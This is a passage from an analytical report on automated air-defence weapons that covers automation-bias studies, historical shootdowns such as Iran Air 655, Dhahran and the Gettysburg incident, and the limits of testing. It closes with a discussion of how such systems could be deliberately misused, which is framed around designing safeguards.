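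Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier study who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of the advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 per cent chance of following its advice, compared with 18.2 per cent for the other group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

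The study's figure for algorithm aversion is doubtful. It reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The count is supposed to include only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, and the paper gives 516 trials for the cadets. But 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, would produce about 519 trials with AI advice of any kind. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed was counted as rejecting good advice.

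The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser was described as well tested, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was not. Kahn and colleagues interpreted this as well-calibrated trust. Such trust is well calibrated only if the description is true, and in 2003 the Army was describing the Patriot system too favourably to its crews.

Training is a plausible reason for the cadets' better results, but the study does not isolate its effect. The cadets took part three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar, and they scored 77 per cent during practice, compared with 52 per cent for the public. Both groups judged the aircraft before receiving advice, whereas the Tornado appeared on the Patriot display with the computer's classification already attached. The experiment also could not measure how often people fail to act when no alert prompts them, which is one way a veto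 can fail.

More accurate software may not help the supervisor catch its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of automation bias with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. The supervisor of a last-resort system that was nearly always right would have little reason to doubt it when it was wrong.

### Measuring how much a veto contributes

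Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to calculate how much a person contributes to what such a system does. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an event has several possible outcomes with probabilities p, its entropy in bits is:

H = −sum of (p × log₂ p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let Z be whether the system fires at a track and Y the computer's recommendation. Then:

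human share = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the recommendation is known. The person's share is zero if the recommendation always determines the outcome, because no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if the outcome is unrelated to the recommendation.

Suppose a computer examines 1,000 tracks and recommends firing at 100. An officer can veto any shot, does so once, and never orders a shot the computer advised against.

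1. The system fires at 99 tracks out of 1,000, so H(Z) is 0.466 bits.
2. For the 900 tracks that the computer cleared, the outcome is certain and the entropy is zero.
3. For the other 100, the chance of a veto is 1 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.081 bits. Averaged over all 1,000 tracks, that is 0.0081 bits.
4. The officer's share is 0.0081 ÷ 0.466, or 1.7 per cent.

The officer formally had the final say over every shot, but almost always did what the computer recommended.

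In Douer and Meyer's example, a fifth of the objects are targets, and the person and the computer observe different features of each object. The human share falls below 20 per cent when the computer is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the computer is more than three times as good. When both are equally good, the share is 40 to 60 per cent if they are skilled and 60 to 80 per cent if they are not. These results assume a rational person who knows how reliable the computer is and judges each kind of error to be as serious as its designers do. Someone who trusts the computer too much would contribute less.

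The measure captures an officer's influence but not the quality of their judgment. An officer who vetoed 50 of the 100 shots by tossing a coin would be useless but have a share of 35 per cent, while the officer with a share of 1.7 per cent may have used their only veto to save an airliner. The formula treats all tracks alike, so it gives little weight to the rare decision for which a last-resort system most needs a person. It also ignores time, so approval and veto get the same score in this example, although they lead to opposite results when nobody responds.

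Douer and Meyer's main warning holds despite these limits. A rule that requires a person in the loop can leave that person blamed for an outcome they barely influenced. The recommended reprimand after the F/A-18 shootdown shows how this can happen.

### Iran Air 655

People also make fatal errors when the computer's data are right. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. The airliner was climbing inside a civil air corridor and sending a civil transponder code, but the cruiser's crew took it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people aboard.

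The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's accounts with the ship's Aegis recordings. Men in the control room had reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the recordings showed it climbing throughout. The investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they read.

Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, stating that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output. The Navy's findings support the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the correct height and transponder code, which the crew then had to interpret. The large screens in front of the captain did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive height readings during a gun battle. Later analysts add that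 the computer had given the airliner a new track number and reused the old one for a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about the old number would have received data for the wrong aircraft.

A software interlock that blocked fire at climbing aircraft with a civil code would have stopped this shot, though an attacker could imitate both the climb and the code. The case is therefore a good argument for letting software veto a person's decision to fire. It is a weaker argument for automatic fire, because an aircraft that came from a shared airport, headed towards a ship in combat and did not answer the ship's warnings could also have met the conditions of a badly written trigger rule.

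### Peru's interception programme

Between 1995 and 2001, CIA surveillance aircraft helped Peru's air force find and stop suspected drug flights. Under the agreed procedure, the Peruvians had to try to identify the aircraft, warn it by radio, signal to it visually and fire warning shots, and a senior Peruvian officer had to approve an attack.

On 20 April 2001, a Peruvian fighter fired on a Cessna floatplane carrying a family of American missionaries, killing Veronica Bowers and her infant daughter Charity. Her husband, son and the pilot survived. Americans aboard a surveillance aircraft had doubted that the Cessna was a drug flight, but they had no authority over the Peruvian chain of command, and they and the Peruvians struggled to understand each other.

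A report completed by the CIA's Inspector General in 2008 found that people in the programme had routinely disregarded the required steps, not only in the shootdown that killed the missionaries. In many cases, fighters shot down an aircraft within two or three minutes of sighting it, without properly identifying it, giving the required warnings or leaving the pilot time to respond. CIA officers knew about most of these violations and condoned them.

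The crews in Peru had enough time, because a light aircraft suspected of carrying drugs poses no immediate threat to life and the fighters could have followed it. They did not use the time that the procedure allowed them, and nothing forced them to change this, because attacks on most of their earlier targets had drawn no public protest.

Software could have enforced the order of the steps by keeping the guns locked until a crew had logged each one. But a crew could still have logged warnings it never gave. A recording of the radio transmission would be better evidence than a crew member's entry.

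### The debate over "meaningful human control"

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, in the debate over autonomous weapons. Douer and Meyer say it is meant to ensure that commanders and operators have enough information to decide consciously and can intervene if necessary. They add that interpretations vary and sometimes conflict.

Supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" want to rule out a person pressing a button without understanding what it does. Hawley encountered this problem in American air defence systems, which for about 20 years had to remain under "positive human control". Nobody clearly defined that term, and officials treated the requirement as met if there was "a warm body" at the console. Critics reply that the new phrase is just as vague, and that a strict version could forbid defences against missiles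 that leave no time for a human decision.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the idea more precisely. They proposed that a system must respond to the relevant reasons of the people in charge, and that its actions must be traceable to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it. The F/A-18 shootdown met neither condition. The director wanted to get ready, but the launcher fired because its status had changed. The director also did not understand what the order would do.

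Governments have also begun to address automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a political declaration on military AI, endorsed by nearly 60 countries, which urges states to train personnel to reduce the risk of such bias. A draft from the UN talks in May 2025 calls for measures to detect, correct or mitigate it. Neither passage sets a minimum level of performance for crews.

### When approval or veto works

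An operator needs enough time to judge whether to engage, not just to agree. There may be several minutes to do this for a hijacked airliner, but six sea-skimming missiles arriving together leave about thirteen seconds for each. If the operator does not respond in time, a system that requires approval holds fire, while one that only allows a veto fires. A government choosing between them therefore has to consider whether a missed attack or a wrongful engagement would be worse. Near civil traffic, a wrongful engagement is usually worse.

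The person also needs information from a source other than the system's own track. Suppose a system monitoring all American air traffic raises 16 false alarms a year. An officer who sees only the computer's picture and approves nine in ten false alarms would cause about 14 wrongful engagements a year. If the officer could also call a control tower or a fighter pilot, and approved only one false alarm in 100, there would be about one wrongful engagement every six years. Being able to check with the tower or the pilot therefore protects innocent aircraft far more than the veto alone.

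Drills have to include realistic false alarms. If an officer correctly refuses to fire in all of 30 surprise drills, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 10 per cent (3 ÷ 30). Showing that it is below 1 per cent takes about 300 drills without an error. The drills also need convincing simulated attacks, because in peacetime the officer would face 162 false alarms for every real attack and might learn to refuse everything.

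Finally, refusing must be a real option. In 1987 the US Navy reprimanded the captain of the *Stark* for failing to defend his ship. It did not discipline the captain of the *Vincennes* a year later, and it went on to give him a medal for his period in command. Officers who compare the two cases may conclude that firing is safer for their careers. The Americans over Peru had doubts but no power to stop the attack. A useful right to refuse would let one qualified person halt an engagement and protect that person from punishment if a reasonable refusal turned out to be wrong. Such a right would not help if the officer with doubts had talked himself out of them, or if the captain decided to fire and nobody stopped him, as happened on the cruiser *Gettysburg* in 2024.

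Human approval can meet all these conditions for most hijacked airliners if someone detects the hijacking early, but not for each missile in a barrage. In a barrage, the last effective human decision is whether to switch on automatic mode. After that, whether the system fires only in extreme cases depends on the trigger rule, the interlocks and the software.

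## Software faults and the limits of testing

Once a crew has switched on automatic mode, nobody checks before each shot that the software is applying the trigger rule correctly. Under Premise 4, the restriction must hold even when part of the system is broken.

A coding error makes a program depart from its specification. A specification error is a mistake about the world in the specification itself, which the program then follows correctly. Patriot's computer was following its criteria for an anti-radiation missile when it misclassified the British Tornado in 2003. An integration failure occurs when systems that work on their own fail to work together, for example when an IFF set receives a reply but the combat computer doesn't attach it to any track. An unreported fault is one that somebody has noticed but the people relying on the equipment don't know about.

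### Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the air base there did not fire. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer calculated time.

When the radar detects an object that resembles a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time since the last detection to predict where it will be at the radar's next look. The computer then processes only echoes from a small region around that point, called the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms that the object is a Scud.

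Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is an endless fraction, and the computer cut it off to fit a 24-bit register. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto web page, puts the resulting error at about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths:

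0.000000095 × 3,600,000 = 0.34 seconds

The Toronto page gives a Scud's speed as 1,676 metres per second, at which the missile covers about 575 metres in that time. The shift in GAO's table is larger and implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
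| 48 | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Patriot loses track of a Scud once the gate has shifted by half its width, which takes about 20 hours of operation. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted by about two and a half times its width.

The rounding alone should have been almost harmless. To predict a position, the computer subtracts one time from another, and if both are 0.34 seconds short, the difference is still nearly correct. Skeel (1992), in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, explains why the errors did not cancel. Programmers had written a more accurate conversion, which the program needed in about half a dozen places, but inserted it in only some of them. The computer was therefore subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, which made the error in the difference much larger than if it had used the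 old conversion for both.

The specification was also out of date. The Army had ordered Patriot for Europe, where it would face aircraft flying at up to twice the speed of sound and would move every few hours. In Saudi Arabia, the batteries stayed in place for days and faced missiles travelling at five times the speed of sound. Anyone testing the system for its original purpose could have run it for a whole working day without losing a target.

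Army officials knew about the fault from at least 11 February, when they received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but did not say how long that meant. They assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to stop tracking targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

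Restarting the computer would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds, so a battery that restarted every eight hours would have been offline for less than five minutes a day. The crew needed only an instruction to restart that often, which the officials could have worked out from the Israeli data. American commanders had no such data because they had decided not to attach recorders to their batteries, fearing that the devices might shut the system down.

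The timing error at Dhahran led to a missed attack, but a similar error can also cause a system to fire at the wrong aircraft. Suppose a system calculates speed by dividing the distance between two positions by the time between them, and may fire only at tracks faster than 400 metres per second. If it measures a one-second interval as 1.34 seconds, a missile flying at 500 metres per second appears to fly at 373, and the system holds fire. If it measures the interval as 0.66 seconds, an airliner flying at 270 metres per second appears to fly at more than 400, and the speed threshold no longer protects it.

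### The *Gettysburg*, December 2024

Faulty equipment was one reason the cruiser *Gettysburg* fired on two friendly F/A-18s in the Red Sea on the night of 21–22 December 2024. The cruiser was directing air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. The group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. People on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, according to Marine Corps Times. When the two jets approached the carrier, the cruiser's crew labelled them "unknown", then mistook them for anti-ship missiles and fired at both. The first missile destroyed one jet after its crew had ejected.

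The equipment that should have identified the jets had been failing for weeks. The War Zone quotes the Navy's investigators on intermittent IFF faults: old replies stayed on the screen, replies in the encrypted code called Mode 5 did not appear, and IFF data did not match the tracks that ships shared with each other. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft exchange their positions, had also deteriorated and was down for about three hours that evening. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) cites an unidentified account that the ship's identification systems broke down an average of 11 times a day.

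CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, notes that everyone involved had Mode 5 and Link 16, which help prevent friendly fire. But the people on watch did not know which functions were working. The Washington Times reports that a new shift had taken over while the jets were returning and was unaware of the IFF malfunction. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems worked.

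At least six safeguards could have stopped the launch. For several of them, the only detailed explanation comes from Eyer, the retired cruiser captain, in Station HYPO. He wrote before the Navy published its findings and relied on people he does not name.

| Safeguard | How it should have worked | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic IFF challenge | A friendly reply blocks the launch | Replies got through only intermittently, and the ship can fire when it has none |
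| Link 16 | The jet reports its own position and identity | The link was unreliable; Eyer cites reports that the jet was not transmitting on it |
| Tracking shared between ships | Data from other ships identify the jet | It was out of order and the ship had not reported this, according to Eyer |
| Continuous radar track | An earlier identification stays attached to the jet | The ship cut its radar coverage to land a helicopter; Eyer says the crew misidentified the jet when it reappeared |
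| Operators on the cruiser | Someone who recognises the jet warns the captain | One operator reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer, according to Eyer |
| Staff on the carrier | A senior officer stops the firing | Nobody gave the order in time |

Several of these safeguards depended on the same software, so they were vulnerable to a common-cause failure. Eyer claims that the Navy delivered this software with serious faults and did not tell the ship's crew about them. He also says that the Navy's engineers had known since 2021 that electronic warfare reports could get stuck. Two Navy officers have partly corroborated his account. One told reporters that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and the other said that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on fixing such deficiencies in Aegis.

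Investigators nevertheless held the captain responsible. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They also found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The public summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the incident to problems with training, backup and cohesion, and leaves out the equipment faults.

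Both explanations can be true. A working IFF lock would have blocked the captain's mistaken order, and a crew that knew the lock was unreliable could have checked by radio before firing. An automatic system with the same faults would have had no crew to make that check.

The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and it had taken no part in planning that night's attack. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total accumulated risk, according to Marine Corps Times. Each weakness may have looked tolerable on its own to the people who dealt with it.

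The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and exploded in the water. A Super Hornet is about 18 metres long, so the missile missed by roughly 18 to 37 metres, close enough for the crew to feel the aircraft shake. CAPSS credits the crew's evasive manoeuvre for the miss. The explosion is hard to reconcile with The Washington Times report that the missile deactivated. The published findings establish where the missile went but not why it missed, and they record no successful abort.

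### Patriot's test results

Six years after the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the system was still misidentifying targets in tests. DOT&E's *Patriot/Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*, a 2009 review by the Pentagon's office for operational testing, covers trials of a new software version. Patriot met most of the objectives, but in the ground tests it misclassified some targets, engaged some it should have left alone, failed to engage others it should have fired at, and fired too many interceptors at some. The review does not give the number of errors or attempts, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

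In those trials, the Army could not test Mode 5 IFF, which is meant to prevent friendly fire. The Federal Aviation Administration was concerned that the equipment could also transmit a type of signal used in civil air traffic control, and the solution was to disable that capability. In a separate exercise with soldiers, nobody practised moving or resupplying the battery, for lack of time and money. Of 102 critical crew tasks, the Army confirmed 19 as written, made small changes to another 19, rewrote 46 and could not test 18.

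There were few flight tests, and some failed for mechanical reasons. In a July 2009 test against a target aircraft, two of three interceptors did not launch. In another test, the Army had only one interceptor available, so it fired one at a ballistic missile instead of the two its doctrine calls for.

DOT&E's later review, for fiscal year 2018, covers software intended to improve identification and reduce false tracks. It rates the new version as equal to or better than its predecessor, but says that reliability and training still fell short and that new problems appeared in how soldiers and equipment worked together. The details are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether wrongful engagements became less common in tests.

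### How many flights a test would need

Engineers could let a last-resort system watch real air traffic with its launchers disconnected, and count how often it would have fired at an innocent aircraft. If the true error rate is p per flight, the chance of seeing no errors in n flights is:

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

The chance of seeing no errors in n flights falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, where p is the error rate per flight. If the error rate were higher than 3/n, the engineers would therefore have had at least a 95 per cent chance of seeing an error. After n flights without one, they can take 3/n as the upper bound on the rate, with 95 per cent confidence.

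For half of all peacetime alarms over the United States to be real, the error rate has to be below about 6 in a billion flights, or one in 162 million. Showing this takes three times that many flights, about 490 million, without an error. At the present volume of American traffic, the test would last 30 years.

| Flights without an error | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrongful engagements a year that the bound still allows |
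|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 162,000 |
| 41,000 | 1 in 13,700 | 1,200 |
| 16.2 million (one year) | 1 in 5.4 million | 3 |
| 486 million (30 years) | 1 in 162 million | 0.1 |

One error during the test would raise the bound to about 4.7/n and extend the test to 47 years. Even a system with a true error rate ten times lower than required would have a 26 per cent chance of making at least one error in 486 million flights.

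The calculation also assumes that nobody changes the system during the test. The Army modified Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict. Engineers can argue that most of the old evidence still applies after a change, but at Dhahran a change to part of the program had stopped the timing errors from cancelling out.

The test conditions must also match those in which the system will operate. A thousand successful eight-hour runs of Patriot would have put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3 per cent per run, but the system would still have lost its target on the first 100-hour run. Thirty years of ordinary traffic might include very few flights through heavy jamming, or past a battery whose IFF set had just broken down.

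Missed attacks are easier to test for, because a government can tolerate more of them. Sixty simulated attacks without a miss are enough to show that the system misses fewer than 5 per cent (3 ÷ 60), provided the simulated attacks resemble real ones.

Aviation regulators accept an airliner's equipment without testing of this length. Confirming that it meets their limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take 3 billion hours, or more than 300 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night. Instead, engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts, and regulators judge software by how carefully its developers specified, reviewed and tested it. This works well for airliners because their equipment operates all day in conditions that engineers understand, so weaknesses soon appear. A last-resort system, however, might not fire for decades,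 and the emergency that triggered it would probably be unlike anything in its records.

### Simulation, proof and simpler designs

Simulation can supply enough flights. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than real traffic covers 30 years in 11 days, and its operators can add jamming, broken transponders and attacks as often as they like. But the upper bound on the error rate then applies only to simulated flights. If one real flight in a million involves something the simulator leaves out, and the system wrongly fires at one in a hundred of those, these errors alone amount to 10 per billion flights, more than the 6 per billion allowed for all causes together.

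In a later report on Pentagon software, GAO found poorly defined requirements, testing against inaccurate models, and projects that left out tests of the complete system. Without such tests, developers can miss the kind of integration failure that separated IFF data from shared tracks on the *Gettysburg*. Replaying recordings of real traffic avoids some of a simulator's simplifications, but the recordings reflect only the radars and aircraft in use when they were made.

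In formal verification, engineers write the specification as a mathematical statement and prove that the program satisfies it for every possible input, not just the sample that testing covers. In 2009, Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of C code. The work took about 20 person-years, and the proof assumed that the processor and the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, had no faults.

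A proof of this kind could rule out many coding errors in the part of a last-resort system that releases the weapon, but it can't show that the specification is right. Suppose the rule is "block the launch if the IFF set reports a friend". A program can obey this rule and still fire at a friendly jet when the IFF set is broken. A safer rule would also require a recent test of the set. Mathematicians could prove that a program follows either rule, but it takes someone who knows how IFF sets fail to see that the first is dangerous.

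The Patriot failure at Dhahran illustrates the same limit. A proof that treated time as an exact quantity would not have revealed the rounding error. A proof based on the computer's actual 24-bit arithmetic could have shown, correctly, that Patriot kept its targets for eight hours, but that result would not have applied to a battery that had been running for four days.

A machine-learning classifier is harder still to verify, because nobody can write down a complete mathematical description of how every airliner looks on radar. Engineers can prove narrower claims, such as that small changes to one image never alter the classification. Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) points out that the cause of a misclassification can now be hidden in the training data and in the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. There may be no faulty line of code to correct,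 so engineers would have to retrain the model, which could change how it classifies other aircraft, and then test it again.

Simpler designs are easier to verify. Testers can try every setting of a mechanical key switch, and a pilot or an air traffic controller can understand a minimum-speed rule and object if it is wrong. Simple rules are the best available protection against specification errors because people outside the software team can check them. But they are crude, and a minimum-speed rule still relies on more complicated equipment to measure the speed.

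Some designers propose having separate teams write the same program and requiring the versions to agree. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in 1986 with 27 independently written versions of a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor. They ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than chance would explain, partly because different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. Separate teams also work from the same specification, so if it is wrong, all the versions can agree on a wrongful shot.

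The remedy for unreported faults is a system that tests its own equipment, shows the crew what is broken and locks automatic mode until someone has repaired it. On a ship like the *Gettysburg*, if identification equipment really broke down 11 times a day and each repair took half an hour, automatic mode would be unavailable for 23 per cent of the time. A captain expecting missiles would have a strong reason to bypass the lock.

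Premise 4 is easier to support for missile defence in closed airspace, where the error rate can be much higher without making most alarms false. In the earlier example of a missile barrage, the system misjudged one friendly aircraft in a thousand. To show that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, an air force would have to fly friendly aircraft past the battery about 3,000 times without an error. This is feasible, but the trials would have to include jamming, damaged transponders and batteries that have been running for days.

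## Deliberate misuse

An air force that flies 3,000 friendly aircraft past a battery without an error has learned how the system treats ordinary friendly traffic, but very little about how it would perform against an opponent who looks for the one case it gets wrong. Premise 5 requires the restriction to hold against such people. They may be outsiders who send false signals, insiders who loosen the trigger rule, or a government that lawfully controls the system and wants to use it more widely.

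### Why error rates do not apply

An error rate is an average over traffic. If w is the share of flights that involve a particular situation, then:

p = sum of w over all the situations that the system misjudges

A situation that causes the system to make an error but arises only once in a billion flights adds almost nothing to p, and even 30 years of American traffic would probably not include it. But an opponent who can create that situation on purpose can make an error almost certain on a day of their choosing.

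For the same reason, multiplying the error rates of combined checks gives the wrong answer. If two checks each wrongly accept one innocent flight in 1,000 as a target, both will accept the same innocent flight one time in a million, provided their errors are unrelated. An opponent who works on both checks at once makes their errors related.

Machine-learning classifiers are especially vulnerable to manipulation. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) warns that an opponent can study a publicly available model to find inputs that mislead it. Developers often adapt such a model to a new task by retraining only a small part of it, so a military version would probably have the same weakness. The paper recommends using several different models so that no single weakness defeats them all. Each model would need its own tests.

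Every safeguard against misuse also gives an opponent something new to aim at.

| Aim of the misuse | Main safeguard | What the safeguard opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Make an innocent aircraft look hostile | Compare separate sources; contact the crew | Delay, and a chance for attackers to pose as aircraft in difficulty |
| Make an attacker look innocent | IFF block with secret keys | A reward for anyone who can imitate a friend |
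| Provoke a crew into switching on automatic mode | Approval from outside the battery | Cutting the link changes who decides, or whether anyone can |
| Forge or abuse an order | Authentication; two people | A lost code or an absent person blocks a needed shot |
| Keep a runaway system firing | Remote off switch | A way to disarm the system before an attack |
| Alter software or data before use | Signed software; independent review | Slower repairs, and a signing key worth stealing |
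| Widen the definition of an extreme case | Fixed limits; outside inspection | Slower adaptation to new threats |

### Making an innocent aircraft look hostile

False satellite-navigation signals already make innocent aircraft look odd, mostly near wars. Jamming drowns out satellite signals, while spoofing gives the aircraft a wrong position. Reports of jamming rose 67 per cent between 2023 and 2025 and reports of spoofing rose 193 per cent, according to figures from the airlines' trade association IATA in Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026). The Irish broadcaster RTÉ cites industry data showing more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024, affecting between 700 and 1,350 flights a day.

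Other counts are much lower because they include only what crews report. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recorded about 6,000 spoofing events in one year, a quarter of them during the approach to landing. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* gives the year as 2024, while RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) gives it as 2025. The foundation quotes an estimate that spoofing is 50 times as frequent as reported, which would mean about 300,000 events.

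EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026) assumes that interference with satellite navigation will persist for the foreseeable future. This interference contaminates data controllers use to track aircraft, and it occasionally leads to uncoordinated climbs and departures from the planned route. A trigger rule that treats leaving the route as a warning sign would therefore react to some aircraft affected by interference.

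A mismatch between an aircraft's broadcast position and its radar position is useful evidence of deception only if it is rare among innocent aircraft. If every attacker shows a mismatch and one innocent aircraft in 100 does, the mismatch is 100 times as common among attackers. But according to the RNT Foundation, long-haul operators report that almost every flight from Europe to Asia and the Middle East encounters interference. If most of those aircraft broadcast a wrong position or none, a mismatch is nearly as common among innocent aircraft as among attackers and is very weak evidence. It is least useful near a war, where a government is most likely to station a battery.

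Spoofing an aircraft's satellite receiver does not move its radar echo, so a well-aligned radar still shows where the aircraft is. The crew can also explain by radio what has happened, using standard phrases that EASA (2026) added to its safety bulletin in July. According to the action plan, standards bodies are working on receivers that would broadcast a warning when they detect interference. Such a warning would help defenders discount a false position, but an attacker could send one too, so it should lead to further checks rather than clear the aircraft.

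No one is publicly known to have tried to get an airliner shot down by spoofing it. Current interference shows how easily innocent aircraft can come to look suspicious, but it is not evidence that anyone is trying to provoke a shootdown.

### Making an attacker look innocent

An IFF block makes the secret keys valuable to an enemy, because whoever can imitate a friend becomes immune to automatic fire. Frequent key changes limit the damage from a theft, but they also increase the risk that a friendly crew takes off with the wrong key and loses its protection.

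A safer design lets a friendly reply block automatic fire in every case but allows the crew to override the block, so an imitator would still have to deceive the crew. Designers could instead accept the reply only from aircraft on an expected route. That would catch some imitators, but it would also expose a damaged friendly jet to automatic fire if it took the shortest way home.

An attacker may not even need a false identity. The drone that hit Tower 22 got through while a friendly drone was returning. Civil transponders offer even less protection because they use no secret keys. A civil code can support other evidence of innocence but should never clear a track by itself.

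### Exploiting a predictable response

Automatic fire lets an opponent predict what the defence will do. In June 1982, Israel used decoy drones to draw fire from Syrian batteries in Lebanon, then destroyed most of the batteries. These were operated by people, and a machine following a known rule would have reacted even more predictably.

An opponent may also want the defenders to hit a particular aircraft. In September 2018, Syrian air defences responding to an Israeli raid shot down a Russian surveillance aircraft, killing 15 people. Russia accused Israeli pilots of using it as cover, which Israel denied. Whether or not they did, an attacker who knows that a battery fires automatically has a reason to fly close to another aircraft. A pilot who wants to die can also use an automatic system to get shot down, as the suicidal Cessna pilot of 2009 could have done.

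Systems that switch to automatic fire only in an emergency could also be tricked into switching. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask what happens to Golden Dome's adjustable automation "when an adversary has learned what moves the slider". Such an adversary could stage a threat just large enough to trigger automatic mode, endangering any airliners nearby.

Requiring a regional commander to approve automatic mode makes misuse harder, but an opponent can then influence the decision by cutting the link to that commander. If the battery has to wait for approval, it cannot use automatic mode during a real attack. If authority passes to the local commander, the decision falls to someone who sees less of the airspace. A battery that loses its link near civil traffic should therefore stay in semi-automatic mode. Passing authority to the local commander is easier to justify in airspace already cleared of civil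 traffic.

A government can keep its trigger conditions secret, as Rumsfeld did with the American shootdown rules in 2001. Secrecy makes the conditions harder to exploit, but it also prevents pilots and air traffic controllers from pointing out a bad rule. Varying the conditions from day to day also makes bad rules harder to catch, because engineers have to test every version.

### Forged orders and off switches

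Someone could forge an order to shoot down an innocent aircraft or to hold fire during an attack. About two years after the 2001 attacks, General Eberhart said American shootdown orders had authentication procedures so that "someone can't just get on the radio" and claim to be the president, according to a news report reposted by OODA Loop. He said commanders, pilots and air defence crews practised the shootdown procedures two to four times a week. He would not describe the authentication or say who could give the order, so outsiders cannot judge how well the authentication works.

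In one common method of authentication, the sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender combines the key with the text and time of the order to calculate a short code, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the codes differ, the receiver rejects the order. A forger has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of guessing a 32-bit code. Including the time stops anyone from reusing an old order. Recognising a commander's voice can't replace this check because software can now imitate voices convincingly.

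Authentication establishes who sent an order but not whether the order is justified. A commander acting on a false report, like the one about Delta 1989 on 11 September, would send a valid code, and so would an insider who meant harm. If two people must authenticate the order, an insider needs an accomplice, but one absent or unwilling person can block a necessary shot.

A remote off switch can stop a system that has started firing wrongly, but it also gives an attacker a way to disarm the system. Jamming the switch's signal disarms a system that needs a regular signal to stay armed, and makes it impossible to stop from outside a system that continues until it receives a stop command.

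A reasonable compromise is to let the remote command move the system only from automatic to semi-automatic mode. A forged command would then leave the crew able to fire, though perhaps not fast enough to stop several missiles arriving together. A physical switch at the battery can shut down everything and cannot be operated by radio, but someone has to be there to use it.

### Altering software or data before use

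An opponent who changes the software before delivery does not need to deceive any sensor later. Changing the data can have the same effect, because the system relies on stored corridors, speed limits, IFF keys and classifier training examples.

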